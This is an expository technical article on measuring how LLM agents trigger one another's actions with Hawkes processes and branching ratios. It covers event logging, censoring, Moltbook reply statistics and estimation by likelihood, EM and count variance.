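# Measuring cascades of triggered actions in multi-agent AI systems

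## What is counted: background events, triggered events and the branching ratio

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each usually built on a large language model (LLM), that carry out tasks and send one another messages, files or posts. Each agent reads some of what the others write, so one agent's action can prompt a second agent to act, which can prompt a third. Some of the activity therefore comes from outside sources, such as people, timers and incoming data, and the rest comes from agents reacting to each other. Point-process statistics, which seismologists have long used to distinguish earthquakes from their aftershocks, offer a way to measure each part.

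For example, a person asks agent A for a cost estimate. A messages agents B and C for figures. B replies, while C reads the message, finds nothing to add and stays silent. A reads B's reply and gives the person the estimate. A turn runs from when an agent wakes until it stops. If the log has one entry for each completed turn, it holds four entries for this exchange.

| Event | What prompted it | Kind | Events it triggers directly |
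|---|---|---|---|
| A's first turn: messages B and C | the person's request | background | 2 |
| B's turn: replies to A | A's first turn | triggered | 1 |
| C's turn: no reply | A's first turn | triggered | 0 |
| A's second turn: answers the person | B's turn | triggered | 0 |

An event is one action by one agent, logged with its time. A background event (also called exogenous, or an immigrant) is one that no earlier event in the log prompted. The person's request is not an event, because no agent performed it, so A's first turn is a background event. A turn started by a heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at intervals whether or not anyone has addressed it, is a background event for the same reason. A triggered event (also called endogenous, or offspring) is one that an earlier event in the log prompted. A cascade is a background event together with all the events it triggers, directly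 or through other events. The table shows one cascade of four events.

Three of those four events were triggered by another event in the group, so each event triggered 0.75 others on average. The branching ratio, written n, is the mean number of events that one event triggers directly. It equals the fraction of events that were triggered, here three quarters, because each triggered event has exactly one parent. The ratio depends on what is logged as an event. A log of messages between agents would hold three events for the same episode, A's two messages (both background) and B's reply, so n would be one third.

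### Independent arrivals

One episode is weak evidence about the next, and most logs don't record which event prompted which. Estimating n from many episodes therefore requires a model of when events happen. A point process models events as a random set of points, in this case times along a line. The simplest point process is the Poisson process. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) defines it by the gaps between events, which are drawn independently from the same exponential distribution.

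If requests reach a system in this way at 2 per hour, the mean gap is 30 minutes and an eight-hour day brings 16 requests on average. On about three days in four, the total will be between 12 and 20. The process is memoryless, so after 20 minutes without a request the expected further wait is still 30 minutes, and a request that has just arrived does not change the chance of another. This is a reasonable model of requests from many people who are unaware of each other and choose for themselves when to ask. The rate may also change with the hour of the day, as traffic does, without any arrival influencing another.

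Statisticians describe a point process by its intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment, given the history so far. Formally, it is the probability of an event in the next short interval, given that history, divided by the interval's length as that length shrinks to zero. At an intensity of 2 per hour, the chance of an event in the next minute is about one in thirty. Unlike the intensity of a Poisson process, the intensity for agents that answer each other depends on the history, because a message sent a minute ago makes an action in the next minute more likely.

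### The Hawkes process

Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, introduced a process whose intensity rises after every event and then sinks back. In the notation used here,

λ(t) = μ + Σ n·g(t − tᵢ), summed over all events with tᵢ < t.

On the left, λ(t) is the intensity at time t. The background rate μ is the expected number of background events per unit of time. Each tᵢ is the time of a past event, so t − tᵢ is how long ago it happened. The function g is a delay density, which is never negative and has an area of 1 under it. It describes how the reactions to an event are spread over the time that follows. The branching ratio n is the average number of reactions to an event. The product n·g is the excitation kernel, which gives how much one event raises the intensity and for how long. Hawkes wrote the kernel as a single function. Splitting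 it into a ratio and a density separates the number of reactions from their timing, and *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the split form as arguably easier to interpret.

Suppose μ is 2 per hour, n is 0.6, and the delays are exponential with a mean of five minutes. An event then immediately raises the intensity by 7.2 per hour, from 2 to 9.2. The increase falls to about 2.6 per hour after five minutes and about 0.4 after 15 minutes. The area under the curve of this increase over time is 0.6 events, which is n. If another event arrives before the increase has faded, it adds its own increase to what remains of the first.

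The exponential shape is the common default, largely because it makes the computation fast, but reactions among agents may have a longer tail. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents write the posts, found that the rate of comments after a post falls roughly as one over the elapsed time. This supports a kernel that decays, but the curve can't be used directly as g. The area under a pure 1/t curve is infinite, so the tail of g must fall faster or end at some point. Some of the later comments may also be replies to other comments, in which case the curve mixes direct and indirect reactions.

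### The same process as a set of family trees

In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes proved, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, that every steady process of this kind with a finite rate can also be described in terms of immigration and birth. Background events arrive as a Poisson process with rate μ. Every event, background or triggered, then has a Poisson-distributed number of children with mean n, and each child follows its parent after a delay drawn from g. Sorting all the events by time gives the log. *Hawkes Processes* (2015) compares this to a country whose population grows through immigration and births.

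The two descriptions agree because the intensity is a sum. Independent Poisson processes combine into one process whose rate is the sum of their rates, so each term in the formula can be treated as the rate of a separate stream of events. The stream with rate μ contains the background events, and the stream with rate n·g(t − tᵢ) contains the children of event i. Filimonov, Wheatley and Sornette (2013) note in *Effective measure of endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration point processes* that the family tree is not available for processes in which the effects of past events are not added together.

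From the trees the main results follow in a few lines. A cascade starts with one background event. That event has n children on average, each child has n children of its own, so the generation of grandchildren has n² members on average, the next n³, and so on. For n below 1 the sum is a geometric series:

mean cascade size = 1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

Background events arrive at rate μ and each brings a cascade of this mean size, so

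mean total rate = μ/(1 − n).

Subtracting the background rate leaves μn/(1 − n) for the triggered events alone. Dividing this by the total rate, μ/(1 − n), gives

triggered share = n.

The agreement between the two figures in the table of four turns therefore holds for the model in general, and n is both the mean number of direct children per event and the fraction of all events that other events triggered. The fraction equals n only in a steady state, with a constant background rate and n below 1. In the first minutes after a system starts, the fraction is smaller than n because the early cascades have not yet finished.

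With μ = 2 per hour and n = 0.6, the mean cascade has 1/0.4 = 2.5 events, one background and 1.5 triggered. The system produces 2/0.4 = 5 events per hour, of which two are background and three (60%) are triggered.

Most cascades are smaller than the mean of 2.5 events. The number of children per event is Poisson with mean 0.6, so about 55% of events have no child, 33% have one, 10% have two and 2% have more. More than half of all cascades therefore contain only the background event, and a minority of long ones raises the mean. The size of a cascade is the total progeny of a Galton–Watson branching process, as *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007) sets out. Its variance is n/(1 − n)³, so the standard deviation in this example is about 3.1, larger than the mean.

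Both the mean cascade size and the total rate rise steeply as n approaches 1. With 2 background events per hour, the total rate is 10 events per hour at n = 0.8, 20 at n = 0.9 and 40 at n = 0.95. An error of 0.05 in the estimate of n can therefore double the predicted total rate when n is 0.9, but hardly changes it when n is 0.2.

### Below, at and above one

When n is below 1 the process is subcritical. Every cascade ends, and the formulas above apply.

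When n is exactly 1, the critical case, a single cascade still ends with probability 1, but its expected size is infinite. Most cascades are short, and the rare long ones are so long that the average size never settles. Sources differ slightly on whether the whole process is steady at n = 1. Filimonov and colleagues count it among the steady cases, while Laub and colleagues require n below 1 for a steady process with a finite mean. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) resolves most of this difference by noting that the critical case is properly defined only when the background rate is zero. A working system of agents keeps receiving requests, so in practice n = 1 is outside the steady range. At n = 1, with 2 background events per hour and a mean delay of five minutes, the expected rate would rise by 24 events per hour every hour.

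Above 1 the process is supercritical, and some cascades grow until a limit stops them. At n = 1.2, about 69% of cascades still die out by themselves, because an event can have no children even when the average is above one, and a few such events early on can end the cascade. The other 31% would grow forever in the mathematical model, but real systems have limits. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which treats the claims that LLM agents make in a joint discussion as this type of branching process, lists four: a finite number of agents, finite context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), finite communication capacity and finite task depth. A log from a supercritical system is therefore likely to show a burst and then a plateau, and the formula 1/(1 − n) does not apply to it.

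### Origins, and why agents fit the model

Hawkes proposed his process for epidemics, the firing of neurons and complex equipment such as computers. By his own later account, it drew little interest at first. Seismologists began using it in the late 1970s to model earthquakes and aftershocks. In finance, according to *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Filimonov and Sornette were the first to use the branching ratio to measure how far a market reacts to itself. They fitted the process to rapid changes in the price of a contract on the S&P 500 stock index, and interpreted n as the share of price changes triggered by earlier ones. Rizoiu and colleagues applied the process to retweets, treating the original tweet as the only background event and all the retweets that follow as its offspring.

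For agents that read each other's outputs, the idea that one event raises the chance of another describes the mechanism almost literally. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread between LLM agents. In its experiments, the software puts a waiting message into the receiving agent's prompt at the start of its turn, under the sender's name. In one variant, the prompt that wakes an agent is titled as a network heartbeat and invites it to talk to whichever agents it meets. The same system therefore contains both prompts from other agents and prompts from a timer. Moltbook has the same elements at a larger scale. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has over two million registered agents, which can post, comment and mention one another.

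Several groups have built the Hawkes process into models of agents. *HawkesLLM* (2026) gives each node in a text simulation its own background rate and each link its own kernel. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) uses the process to decide when agents in a simulated email network may act, because LLM agents left to themselves responded too readily. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, use it to model AI agents in financial firms that trigger one another's actions, with parameters they call illustrative. These papers show that modellers find the formula natural, but they don't establish that real agents follow it.

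### What the model assumes

The basic model assumes that effects add up, so ten recent events raise the intensity by the sum of what each would have added alone. With agents, the combined effect can be smaller or larger than that sum. An agent that finds five messages waiting may answer them all in a single turn, so five causes produce one event. If agent A had refused to start on the estimate until both B and C had replied, its second turn would have had two parents, neither sufficient without the other. Fixed schedules are harder to handle. The agents in *Mind Viruses* take ten turns each in a set order, so a message can't increase the number of turns, though it can increase the number of messages. The branching ratio for such a system has to be calculated from messages.

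Because g is never negative, the formula also cannot represent an event that makes others less likely, such as a message saying that a job is finished. Laub and colleagues describe nonlinear versions in which an event can lower the intensity, though not below zero. These versions can represent such events, but their intensity is no longer the plain sum on which the family tree and the result "triggered share = n" depend.

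The final assumption is that background events arrive independently of each other and of everything already in the log. Heartbeats at fixed intervals violate this, and so does a common shock, an outside occurrence that makes several agents act at once without any of them prompting another. The resulting error affects more than the estimate of μ. Wheatley, Filimonov and Sornette (2014) showed in simulations that a wrong model of background arrivals significantly biases the estimates, above all that of the branching ratio.

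## Recording agent events and counting triggers directly

Software that wakes an agent when a message arrives can record which message it was, whereas seismologists have no record of which earlier earthquake triggered a later one. If the log includes this link for every event, an analyst can count n instead of estimating it, without making assumptions about the delay density or how background events arrive.

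### What a log entry should hold

Six fields are enough for the counts in this section. The table shows their values for A's second turn in the cost-estimate example, with an invented time.

| Field | Entry for A's second turn | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:04:12 | measuring delays, and how long an event has had to draw a response |
| Agent | A | separating reactions to other agents from an agent's reactions to itself |
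| Event type | turn ending in a message | counting turns and messages separately |
| What woke the agent | message from another agent | telling background events from triggered ones |
| Parent event | B's turn | counting children |
| What the agent had read | the person's request, A's first turn, B's reply | finding other possible parents |

A person, another agent, a timer or an outside feed usually wakes an agent. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a documentation page for an open-source agent platform, describes how a background process can also wake an agent when the process finishes, in addition to a scheduled check (every 30 minutes by default) and events that a person sends by hand. The agent will usually have started that process itself, so the new turn is a triggered event whose parent is the agent's own earlier turn. The same applies to a timer that an agent set after reading a message,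 so the log should also record who set each timer.

Some parent links are more trustworthy than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, distinguishes links that the software wrote during the run, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent itself declared. It rates declared links as the least trustworthy, because a model may cite a passage it did not use. It does not count time order alone as a link. The survey also distinguishes what started a step from what shaped its content. Software that starts a step in response to an event can log that event directly as the trigger, because the step would not otherwise have started. Analysts always have to infer what shaped the content, for example by replaying the run with something removed.

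The list of what an agent had read matters because the agent may respond to a different event from the one that activated it. *AgentPanel* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public forum where LLM agents discuss scientific questions. The software activates an agent on a forum event or a timer, then shows it the triggering event, its own past actions and a ranked selection of threads. An agent activated by a reply in one thread may therefore write in another.

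Outside researchers rarely have lists of what agents saw. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) instead used copies of Moltbook's feeds, saved at intervals, to estimate what agents could have seen, and it describes the resulting exposure figures as lower bounds. It also identified each interaction by its source, type, target and time, so that collecting the same comment twice did not add a second event.

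### How the choice of event fixes the answer

Suppose a person gives one agent a task, and the agent makes 20 tool calls (requests to a search engine, a file system or another program), each following from the result of the previous one. In a log with one entry per tool call, the first call is a background event and the other 19 are triggered, so n is 19/20, or 0.95. The formula 1/(1 − n) gives a mean cascade size of 20, which is correct but reflects only the length of the task, since no agent has prompted another. In a log with one entry per turn, the same task is a single background event and n is 0.

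Most real logs mix the two kinds of triggering. Suppose every turn contains 20 tool calls and triggers an average of 0.6 turns by other agents. Those 20 calls then trigger 19 calls within the same turn and an average of 0.6 calls that open other agents' turns, so the ratio per call is 19.6/20, or 0.98. The ratio per call reaches 1 exactly when the ratio per turn does, so changing the unit does not move the critical point. But it shrinks the distance from that point twentyfold, from 0.4 to 0.02. It would be a serious mistake to read 0.98 as a sign of near-runaway interaction, and a small counting error at this level could hide a real change in how agents respond to each other.

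The completed turn is usually a better unit than the tool call for studying how agents prompt other agents. An analyst who has only tool-call data can group the calls into turns or count self-triggered events separately.

### Counting children, and the edges of the log

Once each event's parent is recorded, we can count how many later events each event triggered directly, then average those counts over all events.

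Some events near the start of the log were triggered by parents that occurred before the first entry. An analyst can recognize them because their parent identifiers match nothing in the log, but one who ignores the identifiers will count them as background.

Events near the end of the log are censored, meaning that recording stops before all their children have had time to appear. If n is 0.6 and delays are exponential with a mean of five minutes, an event logged one minute before the end will have an average of only 0.11 children by the end, compared with 0.6 eventually. Treating its count as complete biases the estimate of n downwards. The remedy is to choose a follow-up time h, use as parents only events logged at least h before the end, and count only children that arrive within h of their parent. This estimates n multiplied by the share of reactions that take no longer than h. In this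 example, with h at 15 minutes, that product is 0.57. A longer h misses fewer late reactions but discards more recent events, so it helps to repeat the count for several values of h and see where the estimate levels off.

### When the parent is unclear

A turn that answers five waiting messages has five parents. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its guide *Creating links between traces* describes links that connect operations outside the usual parent–child relation, with batch processing as one use. Each of the five messages should be credited with a fifth of a child. Crediting each with a whole child would count one triggered event five times, and n would no longer equal the triggered share.

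Agents may also read a message and do nothing. AgentPanel's agents can abstain after waking, and an OpenClaw check can finish without sending anything. A message log omits these silent turns, even though the model ran. Recording them, along with what each agent read, also lets the analyst split the mean number of replies to a message into the number of agents that read it and the share of readers that reply. If 40 agents read a message and 5% of them reply, it gets two replies on average. Adding agents to the group can therefore raise n even if each reader is no more likely to reply.

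A timer may wake an agent that then finds a message and answers it. The turn is a background event because it would have happened anyway, but the reply is triggered by the message. How the episode is classified therefore depends on whether the log records turns or messages. If the timer fires every 30 minutes, a message waits 15 minutes on average, so the measured delays mostly reflect the timer setting.

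Even a recorded reply link does not prove that the earlier text prompted the later one. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) compared about 50,000 Moltbook comments with the posts above them and with randomly chosen posts. It reports that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their own post. It also tested whether such comments discussed the same subject in other words. Among comments with no content word in common with the post, only 29% showed meaningful semantic similarity to it. The paper also reports that one agent commented 1,002 times on a single post.

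An agent that writes a generic comment might have commented anyway, in which case the new post determined only where the comment appeared. But the new post may also have triggered the agent to run, so the comment's wording can't show whether it was a reaction. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running LLM agents, presents its causal links as structural relations between records and doesn't claim that a message's meaning caused what followed. Showing that a message caused an action requires an experiment that withholds or changes the message.

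### Labelling messages by time

If a log doesn't record what triggered each event, one shortcut is to count an event as triggered if another came shortly before it. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) used this method on six LLM agents that ran for about twelve weeks, up to June 2026. The agents ran on a modified version of OpenClaw, woke on periodic heartbeats, could use the internet and payment services, and had no assigned task. *OpenLife* sorted about 10,500 of their messages on Discord, a chat service, into reactions to a human, reactions to another agent and spontaneous messages. A message counted as a reaction if someone had written in the previous 15 minutes.

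Early on, almost all the messages were reactions. Reactions to other agents grew as more agents joined, while spontaneous messages remained few. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed instructions that described each agent as an assistant without goals of its own and kept it silent when idle. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply and came to dominate the daily shares they plotted. They say they can't cleanly separate this shift from the effects of their other changes to the system in the same period, which included merging the agents' separate chat sessions and reworking their inputs.

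The 15-minute rule also introduces errors. A reply that takes 20 minutes counts as spontaneous, and a heartbeat message that happens to follow another within 15 minutes counts as a reaction. If other participants post independently at four messages per hour, 63% of an agent's messages will follow one of theirs within 15 minutes by chance, and even at one message per hour, 22% will. The six agents together averaged about 125 messages a day, or five per hour, so there could be many false reactions.

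The spontaneous share also rises whenever the conversation goes quiet, even if the agents respond to each other exactly as before. This may have helped keep the share high after 9 May, when the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day and the number of messages fell. It does not explain the earlier rise well, because activity was growing at the time. The direction of that earlier rise is therefore credible, but the spontaneous share is not an estimate of 1 − n.

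### Replies on Moltbook

Moltbook's data do record each comment's parent, which is either a post or another comment. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed an archive of the platform's first week, 28 January to 4 February 2026. The archive holds 119,677 posts and, excluding duplicate rows, 223,317 comments. Eziz treated 223,316 of the comments as possible parents and recorded whether and how soon each one received a reply.

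Within an hour, 9.8% had an answer. The median reply came after 4.55 seconds, and 98% of replies came within five minutes. Eziz measures incidence and speed separately, because an average delay over all comments would confuse slow replies with missing ones. The share of comments answered within a time h is a product,

q = π × φ,

where π is the probability that a comment gets any reply and φ is the probability that the first reply, if there is one, arrives within h. For five minutes the values are 0.0942 = 0.0961 × 0.9806. Raising π by one percentage point would add 0.98 points to the share answered in five minutes, and raising φ by one point would add only 0.10. The conversations are short because most comments get no reply, and faster replies would hardly lengthen them. Eziz cautions that the platform's ranking of posts, its moderation or the scheduling of agents could produce the same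 pattern, and a separate test for a four-hour rhythm found at most a weak one.

To handle censoring, Eziz excluded comments from the last hour of the record from the one-hour figure unless they already had a reply. Keeping only the recent comments with replies raises the figure slightly, which is probably why it exceeds 9.6%, the share of all comments with a reply by the end of the record. The difference is small because replies come so quickly.

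The probability π is lower than the mean number of children because a comment can have several replies. Comments received 0.134 replies on average, and 9.6% received at least one, so comments with any replies had about 1.4 each. If the number of children followed a Poisson distribution with mean 0.134, as in the basic Hawkes process, 12.5% of comments would have received a reply. Replies are therefore concentrated on fewer comments than a Poisson distribution would give, partly because reply rates differ between communities. In the communities Eziz classed as social or casual, which held 85% of the comments, 11% of comments received a reply, with a median delay of 4.5 seconds. In technical communities, 1.7% received a reply, with a median delay of 104 seconds.

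The number of children also falls sharply with depth. Posts with at least one comment had 5.57 direct comments on average, those comments had 0.153 replies each, and the replies had 0.008. A model with one fixed ratio for all comments can't reproduce this. In Eziz's fitted version, about 1.1% of threads reach a depth of three or more, compared with 0.13% in the data.

Eziz applied the same methods to 9,878 comments from six technical communities on Reddit, a forum for people, over nearly the same days. On Reddit, 36.2% of comments got a reply, and the median delay was 39 minutes. A five-minute follow-up catches nearly every Moltbook reply but would miss most Reddit replies, so an analyst comparing two systems has to choose an h that suits the slower one. The two sites also differ in subject matter, and Eziz could match only 2.3% of the Moltbook threads with a Reddit thread of similar topic,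 hour and early activity. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compared five pairs of communities on similar subjects and found that, on average, 66.3% of Reddit comments were replies to other comments, against 6.4% on Moltbook.

### From reply counts to a branching ratio

The branching ratio calculated from Eziz's totals depends on whether posts and comments count as one type of event or two. The table shows both calculations, using the means by depth to divide the comments into replies to posts and replies to other comments.

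| Parent | Number of parents | Direct comments drawn | Mean per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 119,677 | about 193,500 | 1.6 |
| Comment | 223,317 | about 29,800 | 0.13 |
| Either | 342,994 | 223,317 | 0.65 |

Of all events in the week, 65% have a recorded parent, which gives the observed average of 1/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 2.9 events per post, including the post. This calculation overestimates the effect of adding one more comment. A comment draws 0.13 replies on average, so adding one leads to about 1.15 events, including the comment itself, rather than 2.9.

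Only the lower ratio, 0.13, matters for stability. Comments never produce posts in this record, so a post can draw many comments without any risk of runaway growth. A thread can keep growing only if comments draw further comments, and at 0.13 each generation of replies is far smaller than the one before. Judging by its recorded replies, Moltbook was far below critical that week.

Posts have no parent field, so when an agent reads a thread and then starts a new one, the archive contains no link between them. Every post therefore appears to be a background event. If comments had prompted half of the posts, the triggered share would be 83% and the average cascade would have 5.7 events. Counting reply links thus gives a lower bound on triggering through everything agents read, provided that the links reflect real reactions.

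The archive also has no comments for 41.7 hours between 31 January and 2 February, though it has 38,166 posts from those hours. Eziz thinks the collection of comments probably failed, but can't rule out that agents stopped commenting. If it did fail, the posts from those hours count as parents while many of their children are missing, which lowers the 65%. Leaving those posts out raises it to 73%, and the mean per post from 1.6 to 2.4. Even these figures are probably too low, because the recorded comments start less than three hours before the gap, while the archive of posts goes back to 28 January.

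The gap barely affects the ratio for comments, since most replies arrive within seconds. However, of the 2,063 comments before the gap that count towards the one-hour figure, only 1.4% had a reply, against 9.9% afterwards. At the later rate, about 205 of the earlier comments would have had a reply, but only 28 did. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, although Eziz sets the earlier period aside as too short to be informative. The 0.13 figure therefore describes the two and a half days after the gap better than the whole week.

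Other counts from Moltbook point to an even lower ratio for comments. The share of comments that reply to other comments is also the mean number of replies per comment. Shekkizhar and Earle found 5.0% among 3.5 million comments, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 6.6% among 11.25 million. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 0.07 replies per comment, about half of Eziz's figure, but 7.7 direct comments per post. Together these imply that 89% of events had a recorded parent. This triggered share is higher than Eziz's even though comments received fewer replies, so the triggered share for all events is a poor measure of how strongly agents respond to each other's comments.

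The ratio can be much higher on other agent forums. By August 2026, AgentPanel had 28,165 answers to its questions and 180,621 comments beneath those answers, nearly all from agents. Each answer or comment therefore drew an average of 0.87 comments, compared with 0.13 or less per comment on Moltbook. Cui and colleagues built the forum so that a reply can wake other agents, and they cap each agent's daily interactions to prevent endless exchanges. The 0.87 average was measured with this cap in place and covers very unequal discussions, since most answers never led to a long exchange.

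## Estimating background and excitation rates when the trigger is not recorded

Triggered events tend to follow soon after their parents, so events in the log bunch together more than independent arrivals would. Fitting a Hawkes process to the event times estimates μ and n from this bunching, and can be done even when the log records only times.

### The likelihood

The likelihood of a set of parameter values measures how probable the observed log would be if those values were true. To derive it, divide the observation window, from time 0 to T, into intervals so short that none holds more than one event. An interval of length dt contains an event with probability λ(t)dt and no event with probability 1 − λ(t)dt. Multiplying these probabilities together, and letting the intervals shrink, gives the product of the intensities at the event times, multiplied by exp(−∫λ(t)dt). The logarithm is easier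 to work with:

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt.

The sum is larger when the intensity was high at the times events occurred. The integral is larger when the intensity was high overall, so subtracting it penalizes parameter values that predict too many events. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the values of μ, n and the parameters of the delay density g that maximize log L.

For exponential delays, g(t) = βe^(−βt), where β is the decay rate and 1/β the mean delay. The log-likelihood becomes

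log L = Σ log(μ + nβAᵢ) − μT − n Σ (1 − e^(−β(T − tᵢ))),

where Aᵢ is the sum of e^(−β(tᵢ − tⱼ)) over all events j before event i. A direct calculation of these sums needs one term for every pair of events, or about 59 billion terms for the posts and comments in Eziz's Moltbook archive. The exponential shape allows a shortcut. Between one event and the next, the remaining effects of all earlier events shrink by the same factor, so

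A₁ = 0 and Aᵢ = e^(−β(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)) · (1 + Aᵢ₋₁).

Each event then needs only one short calculation. Laub and colleagues credit the method to Ozaki (1979). It also works for a sum of several exponentials, but not for a pure power law.

No formula gives the maximum, so a computer has to search for it. Laub and colleagues warn that the log-likelihood can be so flat near its maximum that the answer depends on where the search starts. It can also have several peaks, and the highest is not always the right one. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) describes a case from financial data. The exchange had bundled events under one timestamp, and analysts had then spread them at random within the millisecond. The highest peak reflected little more than this artificial bunching, while a lower one matched the real dynamics better. Software that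 logs agents' events in batches could cause the same problem, so it is worth starting the search from several points and checking that the fitted delays are plausible.

### Assigning parents by probability

The expectation-maximisation (EM) method assigns a probability to each possible parent link and sums these probabilities instead of counting recorded links. *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (Wheatley, Filimonov and Sornette, 2014) sets out a general version. For the basic Hawkes process with exponential delays, the method starts from guessed values of μ, n and β and repeats two steps.

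1. For each event i, calculate the probability that it was a background event, μ/λ(tᵢ), and the probability that it was a child of each earlier event j, nβe^(−β(tᵢ − tⱼ))/λ(tᵢ).
2. Divide the sum of the background probabilities by T to get a new μ. Divide the sum of all the parent–child probabilities by Σ(1 − e^(−β(T − tᵢ))) to get a new n.

The first step calculates the probability that an event belongs to the background stream, or to a particular parent's stream of children, as that stream's share of the total intensity when the event occurs. The second step divides by slightly less than the number of events, because it weights each event by the fraction of its children expected to arrive before the log ended. This weighting corrects for censoring.

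Suppose a five-hour log records events at 1, 1.5 and 4 hours, and the starting values are μ = 0.3 per hour, n = 0.5 and β = 2 per hour. Each event initially raises the intensity by nβ = 1 per hour. At 1.5 hours, e^(−1) = 0.368 of the first event's effect remains, so the intensity is 0.3 + 0.368 = 0.668 per hour. By 4 hours, the effects of both earlier events have almost disappeared.

| Time of event | Intensity | Probability of background | Probability of being a child of the event at 1 h | Probability of being a child of the event at 1.5 h |
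|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 0.300 | 1 | – | – |
| 1.5 h | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.55 | – |
| 4 h | 0.309 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The background probabilities sum to 2.42 events, and the other 0.58 of an event is triggered. Dividing 2.42 by five hours gives μ = 0.48. Dividing 0.58 by 2.86 gives n = 0.20. The divisor is 2.86 rather than 3 because the last event had only an hour to trigger others. The next repetition starts from these values. A full fit would also update β, using the delays between likely parents and children, but here β stays at 2.

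At the starting values, the log intensities sum to −2.78 and the integrated intensity is 2.93, so the log-likelihood is −5.71. A Poisson process with no triggering fits best at 3/5 = 0.6 events per hour, where its log-likelihood is 3 log 0.6 − 3 = −4.53. The starting values therefore fit worse than a model with no triggering. The first EM repetition raises the log-likelihood to −4.90, and the second gives μ = 0.55 and n = 0.08. With further repetitions, n falls towards 0 and μ rises towards 0.6, which are the values for the Poisson process. The best estimate of n is also 0 for other values of β.

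These three events don't justify claiming that any of them triggered another. The probability of 0.55 came mostly from the guess that n was 0.5, so it is not good evidence that the events at 1 and 1.5 hours were a message and its reply.

Wheatley and colleagues note that a repetition never lowers the likelihood, and that the method usually converges in fewer than 50 repetitions. Given enough events, the final probabilities are a better guide than a fixed cut-off such as the 15-minute rule in *OpenLife*. With μ = 2 per hour, n = 0.6 and a mean delay of five minutes, the probability that an event was triggered is 0.75 if it comes one minute after a single earlier event, and 0.15 if it comes 15 minutes after. Where a log records only some parents, the analyst can set the probabilities of the known links to 1 and estimate the rest. The estimates use only the event times, so they are weaker evidence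 about any particular message than a link that the software recorded during the run.

### A quick estimate from counts

Hardiman and Bouchaud offer a much simpler method that needs no search and no assumption about the shape of g. Divide the log into windows of equal length, count the events in each, and calculate the mean and variance of the counts. In a Poisson process the two are equal. Triggering raises the variance because events come in cascades, and over long windows

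variance / mean → 1/(1 − n)², so n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance).

A ratio of 6.25 gives n = 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6.

The formula follows from the mean and variance of cascade size. If a window is much longer than a typical cascade, nearly every cascade falls entirely inside one window, so the count in a window is the total size of a Poisson-distributed number of cascades. The variance of such a total divided by its mean equals the average squared cascade size divided by the average size. Cascade size has mean 1/(1 − n) and variance n/(1 − n)³. Adding the square of the mean to the variance gives an average squared size of 1/(1 − n)³, and dividing this by the mean gives 1/(1 − n)².

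Short windows split cascades, which makes the estimate of n too low. For the system with n = 0.6 and a mean delay of five minutes, the expected ratio gives n = 0.38 with ten-minute windows, 0.56 with one-hour windows and 0.59 with four-hour windows. If the windows are very long, few of them fit into the log and the estimated variance becomes unreliable. Hardiman and Bouchaud recommend windows long enough to capture most of the correlation between events but short enough to leave a good number of counts. They tested the method on simulated logs of about 90,000 events each, with windows 20 times the mean delay. The estimates were close to the true values but slightly low, especially when n was large.

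The choice of window also affects comparisons between systems of different speeds. If the mean delay in the example fell from five minutes to one, the ten-minute estimate would rise from 0.38 to 0.55 even though n had not changed. A faster language model could therefore appear to make agents more responsive to each other when it only made them quicker. Hardiman and Bouchaud found this pattern in trading data for an S&P 500 futures contract. With a fixed window, the estimate rose over the years, but it stayed constant when they halved the window every 18 months to allow for faster trading.

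The method assumes a constant background rate, independent background arrivals and a Poisson-distributed number of children per event. Anything else that makes the counts vary, such as a background rate that changes during the day, also raises the estimate. Fixed heartbeats lower it because they spread events more evenly than a Poisson process would. The variance can then fall below the mean, and the estimate can be negative.

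### Choosing the shape of the delays

The likelihood and EM methods both need a delay density. The main options suit different patterns of response.

| Delay density | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | reactions with one typical delay | misses a second, slower group of reactions |
| Power law | reactions that continue over very different time scales | long quiet gaps can push n towards 1 |
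| Histogram | any shape, including two peaks | needs a great many events |
| Exponential plus a timer component | replies within seconds mixed with replies tied to a known timer | needs the timer settings |

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, tested how a few unusually long gaps between events affect the estimate. They simulated processes with n = 0.7, using either an exponential or a power-law shape, replaced a small share of the gaps with very long ones, and refitted each process with the shape that had generated it. When they made 1% of the gaps twice as long as the longest original gap, the power-law estimate rose to about 0.98. When they made 0.17% of the gaps five times as long as the longest original gap, it rose to about 1. The exponential estimate stayed within one standard deviation of 0.7.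 A power law has such a long tail that the fit can still treat an event after a long silence as a late reaction to an earlier one. An outage could leave such gaps in an agent log.

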